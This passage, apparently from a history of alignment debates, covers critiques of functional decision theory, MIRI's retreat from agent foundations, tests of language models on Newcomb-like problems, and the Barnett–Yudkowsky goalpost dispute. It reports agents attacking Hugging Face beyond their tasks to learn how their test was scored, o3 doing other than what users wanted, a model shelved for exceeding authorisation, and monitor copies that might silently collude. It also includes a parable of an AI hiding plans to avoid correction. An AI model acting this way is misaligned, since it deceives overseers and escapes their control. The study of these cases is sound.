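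Schwarz's practical suggestion was to change what the agent wants instead of how it decides. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal theorist who cares about her twin's money as much as her own adds the two payoffs together. If the twin cooperates, the total is $2,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. If the twin defects, the total is $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. She therefore cooperates either way, without needing an unusual decision theory. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than pay is likewise a poor target. Changing the agent's desires works for many of the cases, although a designer might hesitate to give a powerful AI a desire for revenge. Schwarz conceded that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought such situations practically never arise.

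William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, published the other critique a year later. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a woman who is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in the left box because it expected her to choose the right one, and left a note saying so. According to functional decision theory, she should take the left box.

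The theory gives this advice because it scores the plan she would have wanted before the prediction. Let D be the cost of her death in dollars. Someone who always takes the left box finds a bomb there only if the predictor made a mistake, so the plan has an expected cost of

10^−24 × D,

compared with a certain $100 for the right box. The left box is the better plan unless her life is worth more than $10^26. But she can see the bomb. MacAskill proposed the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one, and he thought that any plausible theory must respect it.

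One reply was that following this principle can also leave people worse off. Suppose a reliable predictor bets $2 against a gambler's $1 on a fair coin, and pays its losses only to people it expects to pay theirs. A gambler who has just lost gains nothing by paying, so under MacAskill's principle she keeps her dollar. The predictor foresees this and never pays her when she wins. She therefore makes nothing, while a gambler who pays her debts makes an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 per bet. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the advice about the bomb any easier to accept.

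MacAskill's most important objection is that there may be no fact about whether two processes compute the same function. Suppose one calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and a foreign one shows −7,336. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator runs a different program, which adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. If the minus sign there marks positive numbers, the two calculators run the same program and differ only in notation. Both readings describe the same physical machines. A predictor's simulation of a player has the same problem, so whether the player should take one box depends on how somebody chooses to read the simulation's output.

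Most predictors also don't simulate anyone. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where a player comes from. It isn't running her decision procedure, so functional decision theory apparently implies that she should take both boxes. Demski suggested that the theory's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answered that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He also objected that the theory's advice would change abruptly at some point in a series of cases from mere correlation to full simulation. Defenders replied that causal decision theory's advice can change abruptly too, since a tiny physical change may alter what causes what.

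Researchers have small formal models in which agents reason by proving things about their own programs, and these show that the idea has content. But the models give no criterion for when a brain, or a simulation of one, runs the same program as another. This objection matters less for two copies of a language model with the same weights and the same input, which any engineer would call the same computation. Copies in use usually have different inputs, though, so someone has to decide how similar two computations must be to count as the same. The objection applies fully to a distant civilisation.

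These criticisms leave functional decision theory much weaker than its supporters hoped, but they don't explain why the research declined. Demski was still arguing against causal decision theory in 2020. Acausal decision theory is also broader than the version MIRI promoted. An evidential decision theorist takes one box because her choice correlates with the prediction, so she doesn't need to know which programs are the same. Schwarz's and MacAskill's criticisms probably better explain why functional decision theory never caught on in universities, which might otherwise have kept working on it when MIRI lost interest.

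### More problems than before

Nobody claims to have solved decision theory. Wei Dai, who started the updateless approach in 2009, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present functional decision theory as a clear advance. He thought MIRI might have interested more philosophers by showing how many new problems this line of thought had uncovered. He was no longer sure that his own theory was on the right track.

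One of his puzzles undermines the claim that people who follow these theories end up richer. Take a large group in which 90 per cent follow functional decision theory and the rest follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which is which. Pair them at random to play the twin prisoner's dilemma for the same prizes as before. The functional theorists cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do. The causal theorists defect. On average they get

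functional: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000

causal: 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $901,000.

Everyone in the mixed group does far better than they would in a group of only causal theorists, who get $1,000 each. But the causal theorists in the mixed group get $1,000 more than the others, whatever the proportions, as long as the others keep cooperating.

MIRI made some progress on one of the open problems Dai had named in 2009. It developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts that an AI has not yet worked out, although Soares called it an interesting hint and not a full answer. Dai also knew of no good account of how people, who lack access to their own source code, should reason about their correlations with other minds. By 2023 he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and had turned to the question of how philosophy makes progress.

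### Trained systems and departing researchers

The move to trained systems weakened the argument that designers need the right decision theory in order to write the right rule, since nobody writes a decision theory into a language model. But MIRI never gave this as its reason for moving away from decision theory, and in 2018 Soares had seen training as a reason to seek better concepts. He feared that gradient descent, like evolution, would produce minds with aims of their own, and he wanted those concepts so that people could avoid it.

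Deep learning was already the leading approach when Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper in 2017, and the theoretical work continued for years afterwards, so the rise of deep learning probably contributed only indirectly to the theory's decline. MIRI's second programme might have led to a way of building machines on theoretical principles, and its failure left the theory with no obvious route into a real system. Meanwhile, trained systems improved so fast that slow research of any kind seemed unlikely to be useful in time.

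The record shows fairly plainly that decision theory lost people and attention. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated his team and that he had been out of work for over a month. He planned to continue his research, mainly on when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, and had set up a page for monthly donations to support it. He also thought that secrecy at MIRI had slowed the research, because secret work gets no feedback from outsiders.

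The work later continued at Resolution, an organization that works on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group that includes Demski and Scott Garrabrant, another former member of the MIRI team. Gillen lists updateless and functional decision theory in the tradition the group wants to build on, and its current projects include better foundations for game theory. Some people therefore still work on decision theory, but a group of five is a small part of a field that now includes large teams at several companies. Even Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay it higher.

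The dispute ended mainly because people abandoned it. MIRI would have felt short of time whether or not functional decision theory was right, so its change of course is no evidence about Newcomb's problem. It is slightly better evidence about whether decision theory was important for alignment, since the people most convinced of its importance decided to stop funding it. But they had lost hope in nearly all technical alignment research at the same time. Bensinger did say that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work but had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, which counts slightly against decision theory's importance.

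### Leaving the questions to wiser successors

Many people who find these puzzles interesting still think they can wait. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has to settle Newcomb's problem in order to get through the next few years safely.
2. If people do get through them, they will have much cleverer help, from trustworthy AI systems or from humans with enhanced abilities.
3. Those successors will make faster progress on decision theory than anyone can today.
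4. Researchers should therefore spend their time now on whatever makes it likelier that such successors exist.

Soares and Yudkowsky apply a version of this to alignment as a whole. According to Bourgon, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and let the enhanced people solve alignment.

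The argument depends on nobody doing anything irreversible in the meantime. In 2019 Kokotajlo called this danger a commitment race. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of some resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one commits to accepting no less than 80, and the other learns of this before making any commitment, the other does best by taking 20. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully. If both commit to accepting no less than 80, their demands add up to 160 and both get nothing. A wiser successor could see the mistake but couldn't undo it, because these commitments only work if the AI that makes them can't cancel them later.

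People could make the same kind of mistake by training a model never to give in to threats and then giving it control of something important. Even if the model later corrected itself, it would not fully repair the early fault, as Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed out about agents that start with causal decision theory.

This is a good objection to ignoring decision theory, but answering it doesn't require solving decision theory. Developers could avoid most of the danger by not letting their systems make binding commitments, a rule much easier to state than a complete decision theory. The rule would put them at a disadvantage only if a rival's AI committed first, and they would need to think about that case in advance. That would take hardly any research on distant galaxies and a modest amount on threats and commitments.

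Successors might also have trouble convincing anyone that they have succeeded. People can check an AI's mathematical proof, even with another program, but they have no such check for the claim that it is rational to take one box, and no experiment can settle it. If an AI announced that it had solved decision theory, people would have to judge its arguments with roughly the abilities they have now. One commenter on the MIRI announcement wanted to keep agent foundations research ready for a period when AI could speed it up. Gillen's group plans to use AI this way, though he is unsure how much it will help.

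### Testing language models instead

Decision theory has also returned as a subject on which researchers test language models. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Oesterheld and colleagues, contains a few hundred questions. Some, such as what a causal decision theorist would do in a given case, have an answer that every expert accepts. The others ask which choice is right, which experts disagree about. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory on the rest.

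If that pattern held for later models, it would matter for how AIs treat one another, because an agent that follows evidential decision theory cooperates with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. But the models compared are now old, and ability may not be the cause. The more capable models may have absorbed more of the online writing in favour of taking one box, or their developers may have trained them to be agreeable. A model's opinion about a puzzle is also a poor guide to what it will do when something is at stake.

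In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a repeated game in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. They told some models that the other players were AI agents, and told others that they were playing against themselves. This changed how readily the models cooperated, though not always in the same direction. A consistent evidential decision theorist would cooperate more with copies, so the models were evidently responding to the description without following any one decision theory.

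The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a far larger scale, but by exchanging messages, which requires no acausal reasoning. It would be more informative to give copies of a model separate tasks with no way to communicate, and check whether each one acts as if its choice determined what the others do.

Developers have a practical reason to run such tests, because they often use one copy of a model to monitor another. METR's investigators did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face attack. A monitor that finds a copy of itself cheating might reason that if it reports the copy, its copies will report the monitor when the roles are reversed. It might then say nothing, even if the two have never communicated. Nobody has shown that current models do this, and using a different company's model as the monitor would make it less likely.

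## Charges that AI risk arguments were changed after the fact

People disagree about who won the argument over human values partly because they disagree about what each side had claimed. MIRI's writers say they never claimed that an AI would fail to understand what people want, and they complain that critics say they did. Some critics reply that MIRI is redescribing its old arguments now that language models have turned out to be so sensible. If a claim has changed since people first disputed it, evidence against the old version may not count against the new one.

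### What counts as moving the goalposts

To move the goalposts is to change the standard for judging a claim after the result is in, while keeping the conclusion and not admitting the change. Suppose Tom predicts that a new restaurant will close within a year because the street is too quiet. A year later it is full every night, and Tom explains that his point was always that the food is bad. He has moved the goalposts, but several more innocent things can look much the same to a neighbour:

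- Tom may have refined his claim before anyone knew the result, for example by adding in the first month that the restaurant could survive if the theatre next door reopened.
- He may openly change his mind, by admitting that he was wrong about the street and then giving a new reason to expect trouble.
- The neighbour may have misread him. Perhaps Tom said that the restaurant would lose money, which a busy restaurant can still do.
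- Tom's sister, who disliked the food from the start, may have joined the argument. The case against the restaurant has changed, but neither of them has changed their mind.

In 2019 Richard Ngo, a researcher then new to AI safety, tried to disentangle the arguments for working on it and found that they had changed. He wrote that keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it is a warning sign of motivated thinking. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, thought this was unfair to the people who started those discussions. They had wanted a single AI in charge, for instance, both because they expected one to race ahead and because they expected competition between several AIs to end badly.

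Ngo apologised and offered three explanations for the shifts he had noticed. New people may have entered the field because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original writers may have changed their minds. Or readers may have misinterpreted those writers, who may have stressed some of their beliefs more than others. He doubted that any one of these explained everything, and thought none of them reflected badly on anyone. Another commenter added that AI itself had changed. In this commenter's view, the success of narrow systems suggested that people could build a dangerous AI directly, so the argument no longer depended on a machine that rewrites itself.

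Ngo thought that new members and changed minds were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai objected that any field would show some of both, so that only an unusual amount should count. The relevant question is how much likelier the shift would be if the danger were imaginary. Say that a field with a real problem would change its arguments this much with probability 0.6, and a field with an imaginary one with probability 0.8. Someone who began at even odds should then give the problem a probability of

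(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

of being real. That is a slight loss of confidence, even though most fields with real problems would change just as much.

### Adamczewski's study

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) gave the fullest account of what had changed. He did the work at FHI, where Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*. He found that the book's argument combined a focus on the alignment problem, a sudden jump in the abilities of one AI system, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely.

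The argument for AI risk relied on a sudden jump in capability to explain why people would have no weaker systems to practise on, and how one system could get so far ahead of the others that nobody could stop it. If AI improved gradually, some weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and fail, which would make it harder for a later one to get away with behaving well only until it was strong enough to turn on its makers.

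| Argument | Depends on failed alignment | Depends on a sudden jump | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Christiano and Grace | Yes | No | Left open |
| Misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values | No | No | Rarely |

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Katja Grace argued that AI could go badly even if it improved gradually. If companies deploy misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values may slowly stop determining what happens. According to Adamczewski, Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call this an existential risk. Others worried about dangers that would remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

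This is weak evidence of goalpost-moving. Christiano and Grace did not write *Superintelligence*, and they softened the conclusion, which someone moving the goalposts would normally keep. One reader of the study suggested that the definition of the group had changed. Some people in 2010 surely worried mainly about bad people using AI, but nobody then counted them as part of the AI safety community. The same reader doubted that the arguments divide neatly into old and new. The early worry about whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting itself has nothing to do with speed, and the newer worry about arms races depends partly on the idea that a sudden jump would reward whoever gets there first.

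Another reader pointed out that many people who prepared for a sudden jump had never thought it probable. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance can reasonably work on it. If later evidence lowers that to 2 per cent, they should worry less, but they have no prediction to retract because they never said the jump would happen.

Adamczewski's more serious complaint was that the newer arguments were less detailed than the one they replaced, and that it was often unclear which of them actually motivated people. Someone who holds five arguments loosely can switch to another whenever one is challenged. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* later made such switching harder by listing each argument's premises separately, with counterarguments, so that a reader can see which argument has failed and whether another shares the faulty premise.

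### The quarrel over a 2007 essay

The best-documented charge concerns Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a device called the Outcome Pump gets a man's mother out of a burning building by blowing it up. By 2023 people were citing the essay as a failed prediction that AI would lack common sense. That October, Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* rejected this reading but argued instead that MIRI had expected human values to be hard to specify, that GPT-4 had made this look easier, and that MIRI's writers should say so.

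Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can. He conceded that his old explanations, written without GPT-4 in mind, lacked disclaimers they now needed. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was arguing with a stereotyped opponent instead of with him.

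Early in 2024 Yudkowsky asked whether he was "making up post-hoc excuses". He answered that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict people's views on the burning building, he would have said that it obviously could. He wrote that the essay was about how much information has to get into a machine's preferences, perhaps 13,333 bits, and that it did not rule out that this could be as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions. In May he added a preface to the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as a claim about what a superintelligence could not understand.

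Barnett was unsure whether the preface was about him. In October 2024 he wrote below the essay that he had never read it that way, and that the story plainly illustrated what people now call the outer alignment problem. Outer alignment means the objective developers set for a system matches what they want, and inner alignment means the trained system pursues that objective. Yudkowsky called this anachronistic because someone else had invented the distinction years after he wrote the essay. He also did not accept that alignment divides that way. Barnett said he was using the term only as a description.

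A later term can fit an earlier text, just as a historian can say that bacteria caused a medieval plague. Yudkowsky's objection to the division itself is more substantial. But his colleague Soares had made a similar distinction in his 2017 talk, with one arrow pointing to the objective and another to the part of the system that maximises it. In September 2023, a group of animators adapted the essay, with Yudkowsky approving their small changes to the text, and introduced it as the start of a series on outer alignment. He may have approved only the script, but the label was evidently natural.

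### What the old texts support

The best evidence that Yudkowsky expected AI to understand people is a story from a talk he gave in 2016. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. It asks them, in English, whether it may inject people with heroin, and they add a penalty for drugs. As it grows more capable, it works out that they would object to its next plan, altering people's brains, and would change its goal if they knew. Because it understands its makers very well, it can hide the plan by behaving reassuringly, and they are delighted by how many moral problems it now gets right.

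The 2007 essay fits this too. The Pump has no mind, and Yudkowsky also warned that a more intelligent genie would find worse ways to grant a wish. If the problem were poor understanding, a more intelligent genie should be safer.

Readers who reject the preface can also cite the essay itself, which begins by sorting genies into three kinds, partly by power and intelligence, and puts the Pump among those for which no wish is safe. The Pump therefore seems to stand for powerful optimisers in general, including intelligent ones. The preface is literally correct that the example is not an AI, but it does little to explain why so many people read the essay as a parable about AI.

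Barnett's narrower charge has better support, mostly from MIRI's later writing. In his article on the complexity of value, Yudkowsky wrote that a nice AI would foreseeably be hard to make because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Another article on the same reference site described a formula that would work out human values from the evidence, and said that as of 2017 people had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one. Soares told an audience in 2017 that the serious question was how to ensure that "the objectives we've specified are correct". Bensinger objected that this remark only introduced a quotation from Stuart Russell, which was about an AI's goals and not its beliefs. That is true, but Barnett's charge is also about goals and how anyone would write them down.

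Bensinger gave the most useful account of what MIRI had meant. He said MIRI had reluctantly adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain if people could already make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. He said MIRI considered this part smallish but not trivial, and that he now found the term confusingly vague. MIRI did count specification as a real problem, as Barnett said, but may never have thought it the main one. The estimate of the problem's size is weaker evidence than the documents, because Bensinger wrote it down in 2023, after GPT-4 came out.

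Two reviewers of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, writing a year or more later, sided with the text of Yudkowsky's old essays over his recollection of them. One thought that someone who had just read the essays would know their contents better than Yudkowsky did from memory. The other thought the defensive replies came from the ordinary failing of middle-aged people to remember how much their opinions have changed. This reviewer remembered believing in 2007 that nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and described GPT-4 as a reason to change that belief.

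The reviewers are right that a belief counts as a prediction only if readers could have found it, since nobody can test it otherwise, even if the author knows best what he privately believed. Yudkowsky's account of his beliefs about superintelligence meets this standard, because the same view appears in the 2016 talk and other writing from the period. The preface therefore answers the charge that he predicted an AI without common sense. It doesn't answer Barnett's charge, which was about MIRI's position in 2016 and 2017. One onlooker noted that Barnett's case would be no weaker if everything in the 2007 essay were correct.

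Barnett's own text has changed too. After publication, he added an opening warning that he is not accusing MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand human values, and he added further clarifications during the argument. Some of the early replies may have been fairer to the version they answered than to the current one. A year later he called his language careless and restated his main idea. He now said that people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly, whereas language models usually do what the user means. This claim differs from the one about specification and concerns a much larger group of people, but he made the revision openly and said that the two were not identical.

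### Members of one field, with different records

Barnett also made a broader charge against alignment researchers. His example was a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about how a household robot could learn not to break things while cleaning. Barnett imagined that by 2029 someone builds a robot that cleans well, breaks nothing and lets people switch it off. He expected many people on LessWrong to say they had always thought this part would be easy, even though researchers had written many posts on this exact problem.

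Some people had called it a side issue at the time. In a discussion of a 2018 proposal for robots that avoid breaking vases, one commenter warned that methods which work for cleaning robots but fail for very intelligent systems could make the safety problem worse. Barnett thought the commenter was asking for methods that also work on more capable systems, and had left open whether a good cleaning robot would be progress. His reading is plausible, but the warning shows that people distinguished current systems from superintelligence before language models gave them a reason to.

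Shah answered more simply that when he joined the field in 2017, he had seen the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimise, and that this was clearly wrong in hindsight. He said he mostly changed his mind in 2018 and 2019. He also cautioned against reading too much into papers, because reviewers could reject technically sound work for giving the safety of advanced AI as its motive.

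Christiano said his writing had long assumed that AI would predict people's approval well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He worried about plans too complicated for people to judge and about systems that behave well until they can safely stop. He admitted that he had overestimated the role reinforcement learning over long tasks would play. When reasoning models arrived, a reader asked whether he had conceded too soon. Christiano also shared some of Barnett's frustration, and thought Yudkowsky had not really acknowledged how much 2023 differed from what his writing would lead people to expect.

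The charge that "alignment researchers changed their story" is too broad to judge as a whole, because these three men had different records. It is fair to anyone who said specification was hard, saw it become easier, and then denied having called it hard, but not to Shah, who said he was wrong, or to Christiano, whose main worries were about something else.

### The argument after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

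In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) for the general public. *IABIED Book Review* reports that they worry nobody can give a superintelligence any chosen objective, and that they repeatedly say they are not worried about developers programming in a bad one. In one of their stories, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users. Once Mink is powerful, it turns out to prefer strings of gibberish, much as people who evolved to seek calories enjoy sweeteners that contain none.

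The enchanted broom in Soares's 2017 talk had a badly written objective, and Mink fails in a different way. The emphasis has clearly shifted from the objective to the training. The older argument remains, since the book still treats human values as a tiny target among all possible goals, and Soares had already raised a version of the newer worry in the 2017 talk. Of Ngo's explanations, a change of emphasis fits best. But readers who remember the broom might reasonably have expected the book to explain why a badly written objective no longer matters much.

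The best-known critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made almost the opposite complaint. According to the review's summary, it objected that no result could ever force a change in the book's argument. The critics compared the argument to theology because it relies on parables and concerns hugely powerful beings that do not exist. They wanted predictions about the next few years. They also thought the strange behaviour of current models, which the book cites as evidence of alien drives, looked distinctly human.

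The review offers a partial defence. A person can be sure of losing a lottery without knowing which number will win, so someone can be confident about the outcome of AI development without knowing how it will come about. But the lottery player knows how many tickets there are. Nobody knows how many goals training could produce, or how much more likely some are than others, and the authors' confidence depends on both. Their argument could still be right, but there is very little in it that an observer in 2026 can check.

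### The charge against sceptics

People who worry about AI say that sceptics keep changing the test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter repeated a joke he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. He also predicted in the book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter responded that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

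Hofstadter admitted changing his argument and had a good reason to do so, although it looks bad that he kept his sceptical conclusion after his prediction failed. A machine that beats nearly everyone at chess but cannot hold a conversation is strong evidence that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. People can learn about a test when a machine passes it, just as a school may find that pupils can pass an exam by memorising the answers.

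The excuse gets weaker with each use, so it helps if sceptics name the next test beforehand. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, did this in 2022 by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI could do by the end of 2029. His five tests included understanding a film well enough to answer questions about it, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a description. If AI passes most of them and Marcus then says they never mattered, it will be clear that he has changed his standard.

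Another version of the charge is that sceptics called AI a mere tool and then defended agents when companies began to sell them. It is hard to find a prominent sceptic who did this. Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of tools, announced his change of mind in 2016, long before the products existed. Narayanan and Kapoor define "tool" loosely enough to include agents, but they published that view in 2025, when agents were already on sale, so they did not broaden the definition to excuse a failed forecast.

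Sceptics may seem to have shifted their ground because they are treated as one person. *IABIED Book Review* groups those who think superintelligence is impossible with those who think language models already surpass people in many ways and are obviously harmless. The charge would be fair against someone who silently moved from one view to the other after 2023, but not against two people who had each held one of them all along, just as Christiano doesn't have to answer for Yudkowsky's arguments.

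### Lakatos's test

Lakatos judged a revised theory by whether the revision predicted something new that then happened, a test that can be applied without first deciding whether the person revising it was honest. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers saved the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to rescue the theory again by proposing a planet he called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, so that revision failed Lakatos's test.

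The claim that an AI may know what people want and not care is older than the evidence, since Bensinger made it in 2013, but its meaning has changed. The genie in his essay ignored its makers' intentions because it followed a badly written utility function. People now use the slogan to describe a trained model that has picked up goals nobody wrote. Bensinger has acknowledged this change fairly openly, saying that some points in his essay now seemed false or confusing to him, including the idea that anyone could give an AI a hand-written utility function.

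In its present form, the claim implies that people would meet machines that can correctly state what a user wants but do something else. This implication was new in 2013, when no machine could correctly state what a user wanted. METR saw o3 state what users wanted and do something else in 2025, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acknowledged that the attack was outside their tasks. By Lakatos's standard, this counts in the claim's favour.

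It counts for less than it might, because nobody at MIRI seems to have predicted in writing that models of this level would behave this way. Yudkowsky has said that the path to superintelligence is harder to predict than its endpoint. One defender of MIRI's view recalled telling people at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. That prediction came true, but his recollection is the only record of it, and GPT-3 had already been out for more than a year when he made it.

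The test also says little when rival views predict the same thing. Suppose that the view of MIRI's writers gave cheating like o3's a probability of 0.9. People who expected training to produce bad habits, without any hidden goals, might have given it 0.8. And Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, found it most plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour would generalise naturally, as a person's might, so perhaps someone with that view would have said 0.3. The cheating then favours MIRI's view over the last one by

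0.9 / 0.3 = 3,

but over the view about bad habits by only

0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1.

The numbers are invented, and Barnett had added that smarter systems would not automatically be easy to align. He can also point out that o3 rarely cheated on most tasks. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also deserves some credit, because it had listed reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored.

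Some claims are too vague for the test to apply. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of bits an AI's preferences need could be anywhere from a hundred to a billion without changing the problem much. He may be right, but hardly any discovery about human values could contradict a range that wide.

Barnett tried to get a firmer answer by asking which of two observations would count against Yudkowsky's theory. In the first, shops sell strawberries that AI-designed nanotechnology has copied cell by cell, and everybody is still alive. In the second, which could happen much sooner, a model matches the top 1 per cent of people at long computer tasks and can pursue a goal for months. Yet it generally carries out instructions as people meant them, shows no blatant disobedience, and lets people change it or switch it off.

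At the end of 2026 no model clearly meets that description. The longest tasks on which METR can measure agents take people hours, not months, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it went beyond what users had authorised. This mildly favours Yudkowsky, but a later model that meets the description can count against him only if he agrees beforehand that it should. Otherwise he could reply that the model is still too weak for its real goals to show, and Barnett could blame any disobedience on careless training.
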